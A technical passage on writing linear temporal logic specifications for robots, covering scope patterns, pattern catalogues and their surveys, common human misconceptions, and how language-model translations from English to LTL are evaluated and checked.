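| Ordered visit | F(k ∧ F o) ∧ (¬o U k) | Several visits to the kitchen before the office |
| Strict ordered visit | The ordered formula ∧ (¬k U (k ∧ X(¬k U o))) | More visits to the kitchen after the office |

As a side effect, the strict version forbids the robot from spending two consecutive steps in the kitchen, even if it goes there only once. After the first step in the kitchen, the formula's last part requires ¬k at every step until the robot reaches the office.

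Because F includes the present, one moment can count as two visits. The inspection robot can't be in two places at once, but Menghi and colleagues deliberately allow overlapping places, such as a room and the area of the building that contains it. When the robot enters the room, both propositions hold, so F(room ∧ F area) is already true. F(room ∧ XF area) requires area to hold at least one step after room does.

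Nesting with X can also count. F(a ∧ XF(a ∧ XF a)) means that a holds at three or more positions, and its negation means that a holds at two or fewer. This counts time steps and not visits. In the trace {a} {a} {a} (∅)ω the robot visits a once and stays for three steps, so a limit of two written this way is broken. Specification Patterns has a template that counts stays:

¬a W (a W (¬a W (a W G ¬a)))

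Read from left to right, the formula allows the robot to be away from a, then at a, then away, then at a again, after which it must stay away permanently. The three-step stay counts as only one of the two permitted visits.

### Avoiding something on the way

The formula ¬h U a combines a goal with a prohibition that lasts until the robot reaches it. A designer can put the same construction inside a response, so that the prohibition starts afresh with each trigger. Schön and colleagues give the example of a robot that, each time it is at street 5, must then avoid parking lot 2 until it gets to house 4. In LTL this is

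G(street_5 → (¬parking_lot_2 U house_4))

For the inspection robot, G(low → (¬h U c)) means that after every warning the robot must reach the charger without passing through the hazard zone. Replacing ¬h with ⊤ removes the prohibition and gives the plain response pattern, since ⊤ U c is the same as F c. Schön and colleagues point out that a fixed list of patterns would need a new entry for every such combination, and the number of combinations grows rapidly with the depth of nesting. A second version of their program therefore builds the formula symbol by symbol for deeply nested instructions.

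The choice between U and W depends on whether the agent can be expected to succeed. Etumi, Taylor and Farrell (2025), in *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions*, describe a free-flying robot on the International Space Station that must try to reconnect whenever it loses its signal. For a single connection, their formula is

G(¬signal → (reconnect W signal))

With U in place of W, the robot would violate its specification if the signal never came back, even though it had kept trying.

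### Scopes

Many requirements apply only during part of a run. In *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (1999), Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett separated a pattern from its scope, the part of the run over which the pattern must hold, and distinguished five scopes. The table applies each scope to the absence of h, following the templates in Specification Patterns, the online catalogue they maintain alongside the paper.

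| Scope | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Global | G ¬h | The robot never enters the hazard zone. |
| Before a | F a → (¬h U a) | If the robot ever reaches a, it stays out of the zone until then. |
| After a | G(a → G ¬h) | From the first visit to a onwards, it stays out for good. |
| Between low and c | G((low ∧ ¬c ∧ F c) → (¬h U c)) | If a charge follows a warning, the robot stays out of the zone between them. |
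| After low until c | G((low ∧ ¬c) → (¬h W c)) | After a warning, it stays out until it charges, or for ever if it never charges. |

"Between" and "after-until" differ only when the closing event never occurs. On the trace ∅ {low} {low, h} ({low})ω, the robot gets a warning, enters the hazard zone, and never charges. The "between" formula is true because F c is false throughout. The "after-until" formula is false because h holds at position 2 and no charge came before it. If the task also includes the response formula G(low → F c), every warning must lead to a charge, so "between" and "after-until" have the same truth value on any trace that satisfies the response formula.

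A scope whose delimiters never occur makes the specification true, as Dwyer and colleagues note. This gives three ways to write "no hazard before a":

- ¬h U a requires the robot to reach a, and to stay out of the zone until it does.
- ¬h W a allows it never to reach a, provided it then stays out of the zone for ever.
- F a → (¬h U a) requires nothing at all if it never reaches a.

A robot that never goes anywhere, with the trace (∅)ω, violates the first formula and satisfies the other two. The trace ∅ {h} (∅)ω, in which the robot enters the hazard zone once and never visits checkpoint a, satisfies only the third. An agent can therefore enter the hazard zone and still satisfy the third formula by avoiding a for the rest of its run.

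The intervals include the state that opens them and exclude the state that closes them. If the warning comes on while the robot is already in the hazard zone, the "after-until" formula is false, however quickly the robot leaves. Dwyer and colleagues chose this convention because it is easy to write and fits most of the specifications they had seen. Only three specifications in their survey used intervals open on the left and closed on the right.

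Putting an eventuality inside a scope takes more care. Suppose the robot must answer every warning before its first visit to a. The obvious formula is F a → ((low → F c) U a), but F c is free to look past the end of the interval. On the trace {low} {a} ({c})ω, the robot charges only after visiting a, and the formula is still true. The search for c has to stop at a as well:

F a → ((low → (¬a U c)) U a)

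On the same trace this is false, because a arrives at position 1 and the robot hasn't charged yet.

Scoped formulas can become very long. Dwyer and colleagues give the example of a lift that may arrive at a floor at most twice between a call from that floor and the opening of its doors there. The requirement fits in one English sentence, but its LTL formula has five nested until operators.

A requirement can also apply only while a condition holds. Etumi and colleagues use G(moving → ¬zone) for a robot that must not be in a forbidden zone while it is moving. An older pattern, G(moving → G ¬zone), is stricter because it forbids the zone from the first movement onward, whereas G(moving → ¬zone) would allow an astronaut to carry the robot into the zone while it is switched off. Etumi and colleagues describe their own formula as the stricter one because, they say, the older pattern permits the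 robot to be in the zone at the moment the trigger, moving, holds. The standard definition of G includes the present, so the older pattern forbids that too.

### The 1999 survey of specifications

Dwyer and two colleagues wanted to know whether a short list of patterns covers the specifications people write in practice. They collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, including published papers, other researchers and students' projects. The subjects include hardware, communication protocols, operating systems, avionics and databases. They classified each specification by hand, and 511 (92 per cent) matched a pattern.

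| Pattern | Total | Global scope | Other scopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 245 | 241 | 4 |
| Universality (a condition always holds) | 119 | 110 | 9 |
| Absence (a condition never holds) | 85 | 41 | 44 |
| Existence (a condition holds at least once) | 26 | 12 | 14 |
| Precedence (an effect needs an earlier cause) | 26 | 25 | 1 |
| Response chain | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Precedence chain | 1 | 1 | 0 |
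| Bounded existence | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All matches | 511 | 438 | 73 |

About 80 per cent of the specifications in the sample are response, universality or absence patterns, and about 80 per cent have global scope, though more than half of the absence specifications apply only to part of a run. Among the response specifications, Dwyer and colleagues found 41 that also constrain what happens before the response, as in G(low → (¬h U c)), and eight that require the response at the next step.

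The survey's headings only partly match the five patterns that Littman and colleagues list. Absence and universality are both safety patterns, and existence is the goal pattern. Progress and stability have no headings, and Dwyer and colleagues counted 13 progress specifications, of the form "infinitely often P", under universality. The survey is therefore good evidence that response and safety are common in software, but it can't show how often designers need the other patterns for robots.

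The 92 per cent also depends on how the researchers counted. They accepted specifications that were equivalent to a template or close variants of one, and they added some variants to the system after finding them in the sample. About ten specifications were clearly wrong, but the researchers still counted them as matches if the intention was clear and fitted a pattern. People connected with the project wrote 304 of the 555 specifications, including 139 written after the pattern system existed. All 139 matched, and excluding them lowers the match rate only slightly, to 372 of 416, or 89 per cent.

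A third of the later specifications used a scope other than global, compared with 5 per cent of the earlier ones by the same group. People may write more elaborate requirements when they have templates for them. Dwyer and colleagues left it to experiments with human subjects to test whether the templates also make specifications quicker to write or more often correct.

### A catalogue for robots

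Menghi and colleagues applied the same idea to mobile robots. They reviewed 306 papers published in four robotics venues between 2013 and 2017 and extracted 245 requirements in English. They then derived a catalogue of 22 patterns from these requirements, in three groups. Movement patterns describe which places a robot visits or patrols, and in what order. Avoidance patterns restrict where it goes or how often. Trigger patterns describe reactions, such as G(p → q) for an immediate response and G(p → X q) for a response at the next step.

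The program PsALM lets a designer choose patterns from menus and join them with "and" and "or", then produces the formula. With the companies Bosch and PAL Robotics, the researchers wrote five test scenarios that each needed two to four patterns. In one, a robot checks supermarket shelves at four places in order and, if it detects a person at the water supplies, helps them put out new stock. This task combines the patterns for an ordered patrol and an immediate reaction. Existing planning software computed plans from the formulas, and real robots carried them out.

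Menghi and colleagues report that the catalogue covers 1,154 of 1,251 existing specifications, again 92 per cent. They reached this figure in stages. Of the 1,251, 1,216 came from programs for Spectra, an environment for developing robot software. At first only 424 of these, about 35 per cent, matched the patterns or simple combinations of them. Another 442 matched variants of the trigger patterns that the researchers added to the catalogue at this stage. A further 129 matched after the researchers rewrote them without operators that refer to the past. The total of 1,154 also includes 127 statements about the starting state, which contain no temporal operator. The 92 per cent is therefore the coverage of the enlarged catalogue, measured partly on the same specifications that led the researchers to enlarge it.

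A separate test used 436 requirements in English, of which the catalogue could express 370. Two of the researchers independently chose patterns for each requirement. They chose the same patterns for 112 and different ones for 156, and at least one of them judged each of the remaining 102 ambiguous.

Templates need to be checked as carefully as any other formula. Menghi and colleagues compared theirs with hand-written descriptions of the intended traces and tested them in 12 randomly generated buildings, but some oddities remain. The "fair visit" pattern requires that the numbers of visits to any two places differ by at most one. The catalogue gives a sample trace that begins l₁, l₄, l₃, l₁, l₄, l₂, but the accompanying formula forbids the robot from returning to l₁ before it has visited l₂.

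A later catalogue, *Mission Specification Patterns for Mobile Robots* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2022), adds 22 patterns for quantities that LTL has no operators for, such as time, energy and the probability of failure. Designers can combine them with the earlier patterns, for example to have two robots patrol a shop while using as little battery as possible. The new patterns fully expressed 20 of 21 requirements in a benchmark, and the researchers' software could translate 15 of those 20 into a logic with probabilities and rewards.

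Etumi and colleagues tested the robot catalogue on space missions. Of 116 requirements, 41 fitted an existing pattern and 52 were variations on one. The researchers added five patterns, for mission phases, data transmission, reconnection, staying inside a boundary and keeping out of a zone. Many of the variations apply only while a system is in a particular mode, such as a safe mode after a fault. In their frequency table, 36 of the 116 requirements are limited to a mode in this way, so limited scopes appear to be more common in spacecraft than in the 1999 sample. Almost all the experts they interviewed said patterns for faults and recovery were still missing.

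### Building the patrol task

The robot's instruction was to patrol a and then b for ever, never enter h, and recharge when low. The prohibition is the simplest part:

G ¬h

Recharging is a response:

G(low → F c)

Etumi and colleagues found a similar requirement for Int-Ball2, a camera robot on the space station. They formalise it as a response in which Int-Ball2 must enter its recharge mode at the time step after its power is low. This works because a robot can switch modes in one step. The proposition c means the inspection robot is at the charger, which may be many steps away, so F is the better choice here.

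For the patrol, the catalogue has a pattern called sequenced patrolling, which it describes as visiting places repeatedly "in sequence, one after the other". For two checkpoints the formula is GF(a ∧ F b). This is equivalent to GF a ∧ GF b, the plain patrol with no order, even though the same nesting does impose an order in F(a ∧ F b).

1. Suppose GF(a ∧ F b) is true, and take any position i. There is a position j ≥ i at which a and F b both hold. So a holds at or after i, and because F b is true at j, b also holds at or after i. Since i could be any position, GF a and GF b are both true.
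2. Suppose GF a and GF b are true, and take any position i. There is a position j ≥ i at which a holds. GF b makes F b true at every position, including j, so a ∧ F b holds at j. Since i could be any position, GF(a ∧ F b) is true.

The order disappears in the second step because, when b is certain to occur again, "b comes later" is true at every moment, so requiring it at a adds nothing. The proof works for any formulas in place of a and b, so a longer chain such as GF(a ∧ F(b ∧ F c)) also reduces to GF a ∧ GF b ∧ GF c. Replacing F b with XF b makes no difference. The formula GF(y ∧ XF r), which Voloshin and colleagues use for a loop between a yellow and a red zone, is therefore equivalent to GF y ∧ GF r.

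An order between a and b has to limit what the robot does between visits. There are two things to rule out: going to b before the first visit to a, and going back to b without visiting a in between. The first is easy:

¬b U a

For the second, the obvious formula G(b → (¬b U a)), "after b, no b until a", is false on every trace in which the robot visits b. When b holds, ¬b is false, and a is also false because the robot is in one place at a time, so ¬b U a is false at that moment.

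The catalogue's ordered patrolling pattern avoids this by starting the until one step later, as G(b → X(¬b U a)). That works if every visit to b lasts exactly one step. If an inspection takes two steps, the first triggers the requirement to leave b, but b still holds at the second, so the robot violates the formula by staying in place. A faster clock would have the same effect, since a one-step stay would then last several steps.

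The repair is to let the robot finish its stay first:

G(b → (b U (¬b U a)))

Whenever the robot is at b, it may remain there for any finite number of steps, but it must then stay away from b until it has visited a. The inner "b U" covers the rest of the stay, and ¬b U a applies once the robot leaves. For the stricter form of patrol, Menghi and colleagues list a variation that instead uses the clause G((b ∧ X ¬b) → X(¬b U a)), which is triggered only at the last step of a stay. The two versions are equivalent when the robot visits a infinitely often.

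One conjunct is still missing, because a robot that never visits b satisfies everything so far except the until, and it can satisfy that by visiting a once. GF b makes the patrol continue. GF a is then unnecessary, since b recurs for ever and every stay at b must be followed by a visit to a. The complete task is

(¬b U a) ∧ G(b → (b U (¬b U a))) ∧ GF b ∧ G ¬h ∧ G(low → F c)

Three traces test the order:

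- Long stay: ({a} ∅ {b} {b} {low} {low, c})ω
- Double visit: ({a} ∅ {b} ∅ {b} ∅)ω
- Late start: {b} ∅ ({a} ∅ {b} ∅)ω

| Formula | Long stay | Double visit | Late start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬b U a | true | true | false |
| G(b → (b U (¬b U a))) | true | false | true |
| GF b | true | true | true |
| G ¬h | true | true | true |
| G(low → F c) | true | true | true |
| **Complete task** | true | false | false |
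| For comparison: GF(a ∧ F b) | true | true | true |
| For comparison: G(b → X(¬b U a)) | false | false | true |

In the long stay, the robot is at b at positions 2 and 3. From position 4 it gets a warning, charges, and reaches a at position 6 without returning to b, so the second conjunct is true. The catalogue's clause with X is false at position 2, because b still holds at position 3, so the clause rejects a correct patrol.

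In the double visit, the robot leaves b at position 3 and returns at position 4 without visiting a. This makes the second conjunct false, but GF(a ∧ F b) is still true because the robot visits both checkpoints infinitely often. In the late start, the robot begins at b, so ¬b U a fails at position 0. Its later behaviour is correct, so the second conjunct alone would accept the run.

The complete formula still allows the robot to visit a several times before going on to b. A designer who wants strict alternation can add the mirror image, G(a → (a U (¬a U b))). The robot may also keep patrolling for many rounds after a warning, as long as it eventually charges. To send it to the charger before any further inspection, the designer might replace the response formula with G(low → ((¬a ∧ ¬b) U c)).

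This repeats the earlier mistake. If the warning comes on while the robot is at b, then ¬b is false at that moment and the formula fails before the robot can react. On ({a} ∅ {b, low} {low} {low, c})ω, for example, the robot goes straight from b to the charger and still violates it. The same remedy works, which is to let the robot finish its current stay:

G(low → ((a ∨ b) U ((¬a ∧ ¬b) U c)))

On that trace, a ∨ b holds at position 2, the robot is at neither checkpoint at position 3, and it charges at position 4, so the formula is true. If the two checkpoints are next to each other, the robot can also step directly from one to the other before leaving for the charger without violating the formula.

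## Getting from an English instruction to a formula

English instructions usually leave something open, and an LTL formula cannot. A designer can translate an instruction in five steps: fix the propositions, split the sentence into requirements, settle each ambiguity, choose a pattern for each requirement, and read the result back in English. The following instruction to the inspection robot needs all five:

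*When the battery is low, go to the charger and stay there until the warning goes off.*

### One instruction, two formulas

The propositions low and c are enough here, and the labelling function already provides both. A single proposition for "charging after a warning" would be shorter, but it would hide the order of events that the formula should express. *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard* (Danso, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) follows the rule that a translation should show as much logical structure as the target language can express. By this rule, "Mary will not join the team and will not play the flute" becomes ¬p ∧ ¬q, with one proposition for joining and one for playing.

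The sentence contains two requirements. After a warning the robot must go to the charger, and once there it must stay until the warning goes off. Together they leave four questions open:

1. Does "when" mean the first warning or every warning?
2. If the warning goes off while the robot is on its way, must it still go to the charger?
3. Must the warning go off in the end, or may the robot wait for ever at a broken charger?
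4. When the warning goes off, may the robot leave, or must it?

Suppose the designer decides that the instruction covers every warning, that the robot must always complete the trip, and that a charge that never finishes counts as a failure. The word "until" raises the fourth question. *Eventually, Understanding* (slides by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, March 2026) compares "The robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full" with "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination". A robot with a full battery may well stay in its dock, but most people would expect the motor to stop at the destination. The operator U allows the first condition to continue or end once the second is met, so a designer who wants the robot to leave the dock has to say so.

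The first requirement is a plain response. The second is an until that applies whenever the robot is at the charger with the warning on. If the robot may leave, the formula is

G(low → F c) ∧ G((low ∧ c) → (c U ¬low))

If it must leave, the until has to end at a step where the warning is off and the robot is somewhere else:

G(low → F c) ∧ G((low ∧ c) → (c U (¬c ∧ ¬low)))

| What the robot does | Trace | May leave | Must leave |
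|---|---|---|---|
| Charges, then leaves | ∅ {low} {low, c} {c} (∅)ω | true | true |
| Charges and stays for good | ∅ {low} {low, c} ({c})ω | true | false |
| Leaves too early, then returns | ∅ {low} {low, c} {low} {low, c} (∅)ω | false | false |

The difference matters if a second robot needs the same charger. The answer to the third question also affects the second formula. If W replaces U, a robot that stays at the charger forever satisfies c W (¬c ∧ ¬low), so it no longer has to leave, even if the warning stopped long ago.

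The last step is to read the formula back, preferably without looking at the original sentence. A designer who reads c U ¬low as "at the charger until the warning goes off" brings back the ambiguity without noticing. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) saw the same difficulty in their surveys of LTL users, since "Red is on until Green is on" is an acceptable rendering of Red U Green but shows little about what the person understood. It is better to describe the steps, so that the first formula reads: whenever the warning is on, the robot is at the charger at that step or later; and whenever it is at the charger with the warning on, there comes a step at which the warning is off, and the robot is at the charger at every step before that. This version makes it easier to see that the robot may take any finite time to arrive and may then stay there forever.

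### Where people go wrong

Greenman and colleagues began their study after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker's introduction to LTL contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience noticed. Over two years, the team ran four rounds of surveys, three with students from the same university course in applied logic and one with researchers who had used LTL.

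| Round | Participants | Wrong answers, LTL to English | Wrong answers, English to LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2020) | 90 students | Used to find questions | Used to find questions |
| 2 (2021) | 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 3 (2021) | 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 4 (2022) | 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

In the first round the students wrote questions for one another, and a program gave priority to the ones that produced disagreement. This helped the researchers find difficulties that experts overlook. The later rounds used the best of these questions, with a panel of coloured lights or a toy locomotive as the subject, and added a third type of question, in which people judged whether a trace satisfies a formula. In the fourth round, students explained their reasoning aloud so the researchers could tell slips from misconceptions.

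Writing formulas caused the most errors in every group, but some questions were much harder than others. In the second round, 95 per cent of students correctly answered whether X constrains the current step as well as the next one, as did all the students in the fourth round. But half of the second-round students and nine of the 11 in the fourth round treated "until" as weak until. When asked to write that a red light is on in exactly one state, people often gave F(red ∧ X G ¬red), which allows red to go on and off any number of times before its last appearance. Twelve second-round students, three fourth-round students and two formal-methods researchers made this kind of error, apparently because they took F to refer to the first red state.

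The table lists the main types of error under the names the researchers gave them, with examples for the inspection robot.

| Name | The mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit G | Leaving out an "always", or assuming one | Writing G(low → c) for "after a warning, the robot is at the charger for good", which needs G(low → G c) |
| Implicit F | Leaving out an "eventually", or assuming one | Writing a for "the robot visits a at some time" |
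| Weak U | Reading U as W | Thinking that a robot that never moves satisfies ¬h U a |
| Exclusive U | Thinking the first condition must stop when the second starts | Thinking that c U ¬low fails if the robot is still at the charger when the warning goes off |
| Bad State Index | Putting a condition at the wrong step | Writing b ∧ c for "at b, then at the charger one step later", which needs b ∧ X c |
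| Bad State Quantification | Using the wrong F, G or U, or one too many | Writing (G c) U ¬c for "at the charger for a while, then away" |
| Other Implicit | Leaving some other condition unsaid | Writing F(a ∧ X G ¬a) for "at a for exactly one step" |
| Bad Prop | Using the wrong connective or proposition | Reading low → c as "the warning is on and the robot is at the charger" |

Implicit G was the most frequent error in writing formulas, and every question drew at least one answer with a missing G. Some of these errors had the form (G c) U ¬c, which means no more than ¬c. The until is true at once if the robot is away from the charger at position 0, and it can't be true in any other way. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2023) calls such formulas unsatisfiable, which is not quite right. Exclusive U appeared only when people read formulas. The study's quiz slides give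 the example of (Red U Blue) ∧ G Red, which some people thought no trace could satisfy.

Some of the errors came from ambiguity in the English. In the second round, 18 of the wrong formulas, roughly one in seven, were correct under another reasonable reading of the question. For example, the researchers meant "Blue will turn on" as F blue, but some students took it to mean that blue is off now and comes on later. The notation also caused errors. In Alloy, the language the students used, X is written as "after", and some students put it between two conditions, as in English. Alloy accepted the result because it treated a space between two formulas as "and". Its developers agreed to change this.

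The students all had the same instructor, and nobody could test their formulas on a real system. A tool might have caught some of the errors. But the questions were far simpler than most real specifications, and Greenman and colleagues found signs of misconceptions behind some correct answers. A person who writes (x U y) ∧ F y has a correct formula, but probably thinks that U alone does not guarantee y.

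### The 2024 follow-up and the LTL Tutor

In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (2024), Greenman, Prasad and colleagues reported five more surveys with over 3,000 responses. Three of them compared ordinary LTL with LTLf, the version for traces that end. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers.

| Group | Judging a trace | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
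|---|---|---|---|
| 22 students in Britain, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students in Britain, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| 24 people from a research symposium on LTLf | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 31 students in the US, before any lecture on LTL | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| 24 students in the US, after one lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

Writing was again the hardest task for every group. The symposium's researchers did worse than the British students, but they had 15 minutes for the survey during a conference, while the students did it as homework just after lectures on the subject. The second American survey used different, harder questions than the first, so the small drop in errors probably understates what the students learned.

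The follow-up also split some of the old categories and added new ones. "Implicit Prefix" now covers a mistake made by 14 people, whose formula for "exactly once" leaves the early part of the trace unconstrained. In "Spreading X", beginners think a chain of X's covers all the steps in between. Eleven responses to "red cannot stay on for three states in a row" were G ¬XXX red, which forbids red at every position from 3 onwards. "Cycle G" is the belief that G skips ahead after each use. Two people wrote G(blue ∧ X ¬blue) for an alternating light, although this requires blue to be both on and off at position 1. The most common new problem with LTLf was about how many states a trace must have.

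*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) presents the LTL Tutor, a free online program based on these findings. The program generates a random formula, describes it in English, and has the learner pick it out from several wrong ones. It makes each wrong formula by applying a rule, such as deleting a G, that imitates a known misconception, so a wrong choice suggests what the learner has misunderstood. After a mistake, the learner sees a trace on which the chosen formula and the correct one differ. After five mistakes, the program also explains the most likely misconception, and it generates more questions that test for it.

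The program has templates for describing common patterns in English, such as "Whenever α (holds), eventually β will (hold)" for a response. It translates other formulas literally, so F(n → G z) becomes "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds". Having a program translate formulas back into English therefore works best for formulas that people already find easy.

By April 2025 about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, 530 of them (23 per cent) wrongly. Implicit G was again the most common error, at 29 per cent of the wrong answers. The questions are multiple-choice and include traces, so this error rate is not comparable with the 47 per cent for writing formulas. The 2025 paper reports no measured effect on learning. In *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad and colleagues model how the chance of a correct answer changes with the number of questions a student has already answered,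 adjusting for differences between students and in formula difficulty. This can show whether students improve as they answer more questions, but without a comparison group it cannot separate the tutor's effect from that of their course.

### How language models translate

Systems that translate with language models follow similar steps. The system first replaces phrases that stand for propositions with placeholders, so that "go to the charger" becomes p₁. A model then translates the simplified sentence into a formula, and the system links each placeholder to a proposition that the robot's software can report. A parser rejects malformed output, or the system prevents it by restricting the model at each step to symbols the grammar allows. Some systems then ask the user to confirm or correct the result. Lang2LTL and NL2TL, both from 2023, are early systems of this kind, and later researchers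 use them as baselines.

Language models now get a formula's syntax right more often than its meaning. In *LTLGuard* (2026), a small model, Mistral-7B, produced well-formed formulas in 10 per cent of cases on its own and in 93 per cent with grammar restrictions and retrieved examples. The share with the correct meaning rose from 7 per cent to at most 40 per cent. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 93.7 per cent of the system's outputs are well-formed and 27.8 per cent are correct. The system also checks that each formula is satisfiable and non-trivial, and 86.2 per cent pass all three tests. At least 58 per cent of its outputs therefore pass every automatic check but differ in meaning from the reference formula.

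Linking the propositions to what they refer to is a separate source of errors, since a formula with the correct operators but the wrong checkpoint would still send the robot to the wrong place. *GinSign* (2025) compares systems on instructions about traffic lights, search and rescue, and a warehouse. NL2TL gets the temporal structure right in 95 to 99 per cent of cases, but its score falls to between 46 and 60 per cent when the propositions must also be right.

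### Scoring a translation

The simplest score compares the model's formula with a reference formula symbol by symbol. This rejects some correct answers, because every requirement has many equivalent formulas. For example, the response formula G(low → F c) is equivalent to ¬F(low ∧ G ¬c). A score that gives partial credit for similar symbols can instead reward wrong answers. FG c and GF c contain the same three symbols but specify different tasks.

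Logical equivalence avoids both problems. Two formulas are equivalent if exactly the same traces satisfy them. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) defines the success rate on N sentences as

SR = (1/N) Σᵢ 1(φ̂ᵢ ≡ φᵢ)

where φ̂ᵢ is the model's formula for sentence i, φᵢ is the reference, and the indicator 1(…) is 1 if they are equivalent and 0 otherwise. The Spot toolkit decides each case. Danso and colleagues check whether each formula implies the other, which also shows the direction of an error. If the model's formula implies the reference but not the other way round, it is too strict.

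This works only if both formulas use the same propositions. A model that writes "charging" where the reference has c fails the test even if its translation is otherwise correct. Test designers can supply the list of propositions in advance, as Danso and colleagues do in most of their experiments. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), which covers a related logic about what groups of agents can achieve, instead uses a second language model to judge whether the answer and the reference mean the same thing. This method allows different names but lacks the certainty of a proof.

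Danso and colleagues ran the largest of these evaluations. They gave seven models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the propositions and tested them on 306 items based on the questions of the 2022 human study and 141 items from textbooks.

| Evaluation | Test set | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danso and colleagues, seven models | 447 survey and textbook items | Equivalence, propositions supplied | 24% on average |
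| Danso and colleagues, Claude 4.5 | 56 of the survey items | Equivalence, propositions supplied | 46–54% |
| Danso and colleagues, Claude 4.5 | 56 security requirements | Equivalence, propositions supplied | 38–59% |
| *GinSign*, GPT-4.1 with prompting only | Three robot and traffic domains | Equivalence of temporal structure | 42–44% |
| *GinSign*, same system | Same | Equivalence with correct propositions | 26–38% |
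| *NeuroNL2LTL* | Its own test set, with context | Equivalence | 28% |

Only about half of the outputs included in the 24 per cent average were well-formed. Results improved when the models wrote each formula as Python code, with one constructor for each operator. The best score with this method is just over 61 per cent in the paper's text but 72 per cent in its summary table. Most of the remaining errors were operators with the wrong scope, and some models also confused G with F. People make both mistakes too. Since the survey questions are public, the models may have seen some of them in training, which would make the scores too high.

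Reported accuracy depends at least as much on the test set as on the model. NL2TL scores 95 per cent or more for temporal structure in *GinSign* and 6.8 per cent for equivalence in *NeuroNL2LTL*. A single accuracy figure is therefore a weak guide to how well a system will handle a designer's own instructions. Most of the models tested are also one or more generations old as of late 2026, so the figures are poor evidence of what the strongest current models can do.

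### When the reference is wrong

Symbol matching and equivalence both score a translation against a reference formula. If the reference is wrong, a model that repeats its mistake gets full marks and a correct translation gets none. Suppose a test set gives F(a ∧ X G ¬a) as the reference for "the robot is at a for exactly one step", the mistake that 14 people made in the follow-up study. A model that writes the correct formula, ¬a U (a ∧ X G ¬a), fails because the two are not equivalent. Danso and colleagues themselves say that "No more than one thread can have the lock" is commonly expressed as ¬(x₁ ∧ x₂), which needs a G in front as an LTL formula. A correct translation can also fail when an ambiguous sentence has only one reference. A test with one of the two charger formulas as its reference would mark the other wrong.

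A person can catch such cases by comparing the answer with the English sentence. Reviewers in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) did this for six models, including GPT-5 mini. They used reference formulas to work faster, but judged each answer by whether it matched the requirement. This takes time, and their test has only 15 requirements. Reviewers can also have the same misconceptions that led to a wrong reference formula.

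A designer with a new instruction has no reference to check a formula against. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking the user about traces instead of formulas. Its program, PICK, takes several candidate formulas, finds traces on which they disagree, and asks the user to accept or reject each trace. For the charger instruction, it could show a trace in which the robot charges and then never leaves. PICK normally drops a candidate after two votes against it. If no candidate survives, the user knows that either the candidates or the instruction must be revised.

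To test PICK on LTL, the researchers recruited 50 people online, whom they did not expect to know the logic, and gave them three questions from the earlier surveys. The candidate formulas were right and wrong answers from participants in those surveys. The novices ended up with the correct formula in 84 of 150 cases (56 per cent). Trained people who had written formulas for the same questions were right 43 per cent of the time in the first study and 44 per cent in the follow-up. The difference was statistically significant only for the question about "exactly one state". The novices had to judge a median of 13 traces for that question, which had nine candidates, and eight traces for the plain response pattern, which had three candidates.

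The novices had an advantage, because the correct formula was always among their candidates, while the trained participants had to write it themselves. Even so, the novices failed to reach it in 44 per cent of cases. The experiment did not use a language model, so it does not show how often a model's candidates would include a correct formula.

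## Testing a formula before an agent uses it

A designer without a reference formula can still check a new formula for faults. Most of the tests below need only the formula itself. The last, realizability, also needs a list of the propositions the agent controls.

| Check | Fault it finds | How the fault shows |
|---|---|---|
| Example traces | The formula doesn't mean what the designer intended | It accepts a trace it should reject, or rejects one it should accept |
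| Satisfiability | The requirements contradict one another | No trace satisfies the formula |
| Satisfiability of the negation | The formula requires nothing | No trace violates the formula |
| Equivalence with a second version | The instruction has two readings | Some trace satisfies only one of the versions |
| Redundant conjuncts | A requirement adds nothing, or another one is too strong | The other conjuncts imply it |
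| Vacuity | Part of the formula plays no role | A stricter formula without that part does just as well |
| Realizability | The agent cannot guarantee the task | The environment can force a violation |

Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, ran the satisfiability, redundancy and vacuity checks on 87 formulas. Engineers and academics had written them with a graphical tool, from English requirements about cars. Five formulas failed the satisfiability checks, nine of the remaining 82 had a redundant conjunct, and five of the remaining 73 were vacuous. The other 68 passed but could still be wrong, because someone who misreads a requirement can write a consistent formula for something else. Only the example traces or a second version would show that mistake.

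### Example traces

Suppose that after every warning, the inspection robot must charge before it goes to checkpoint a. A designer writes G(low → (¬a U c)) and lists some traces with the verdict each should get.

| Trace | Should be | Is |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ {low} {low, c} ({a} ∅)ω | true | true |
| ∅ {low} {a} {c} (∅)ω | false | false |
| ∅ {low} (∅)ω | false | false |
| {a, low} {low, c} (∅)ω | true | false |

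In the last trace the robot goes straight to the charger, but the formula fails at once because the warning comes on at a. As in the patrol task, the remedy is to let the robot finish its stay:

G(low → (a U (¬a U c)))

The new formula classifies all four traces correctly. The ordinary cases would not have exposed the fault, so the list should include awkward ones: two events at the same step, a stay of several steps, a condition that already holds at position 0, and the trace (∅)ω, on which no proposition ever holds.

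### Satisfiability

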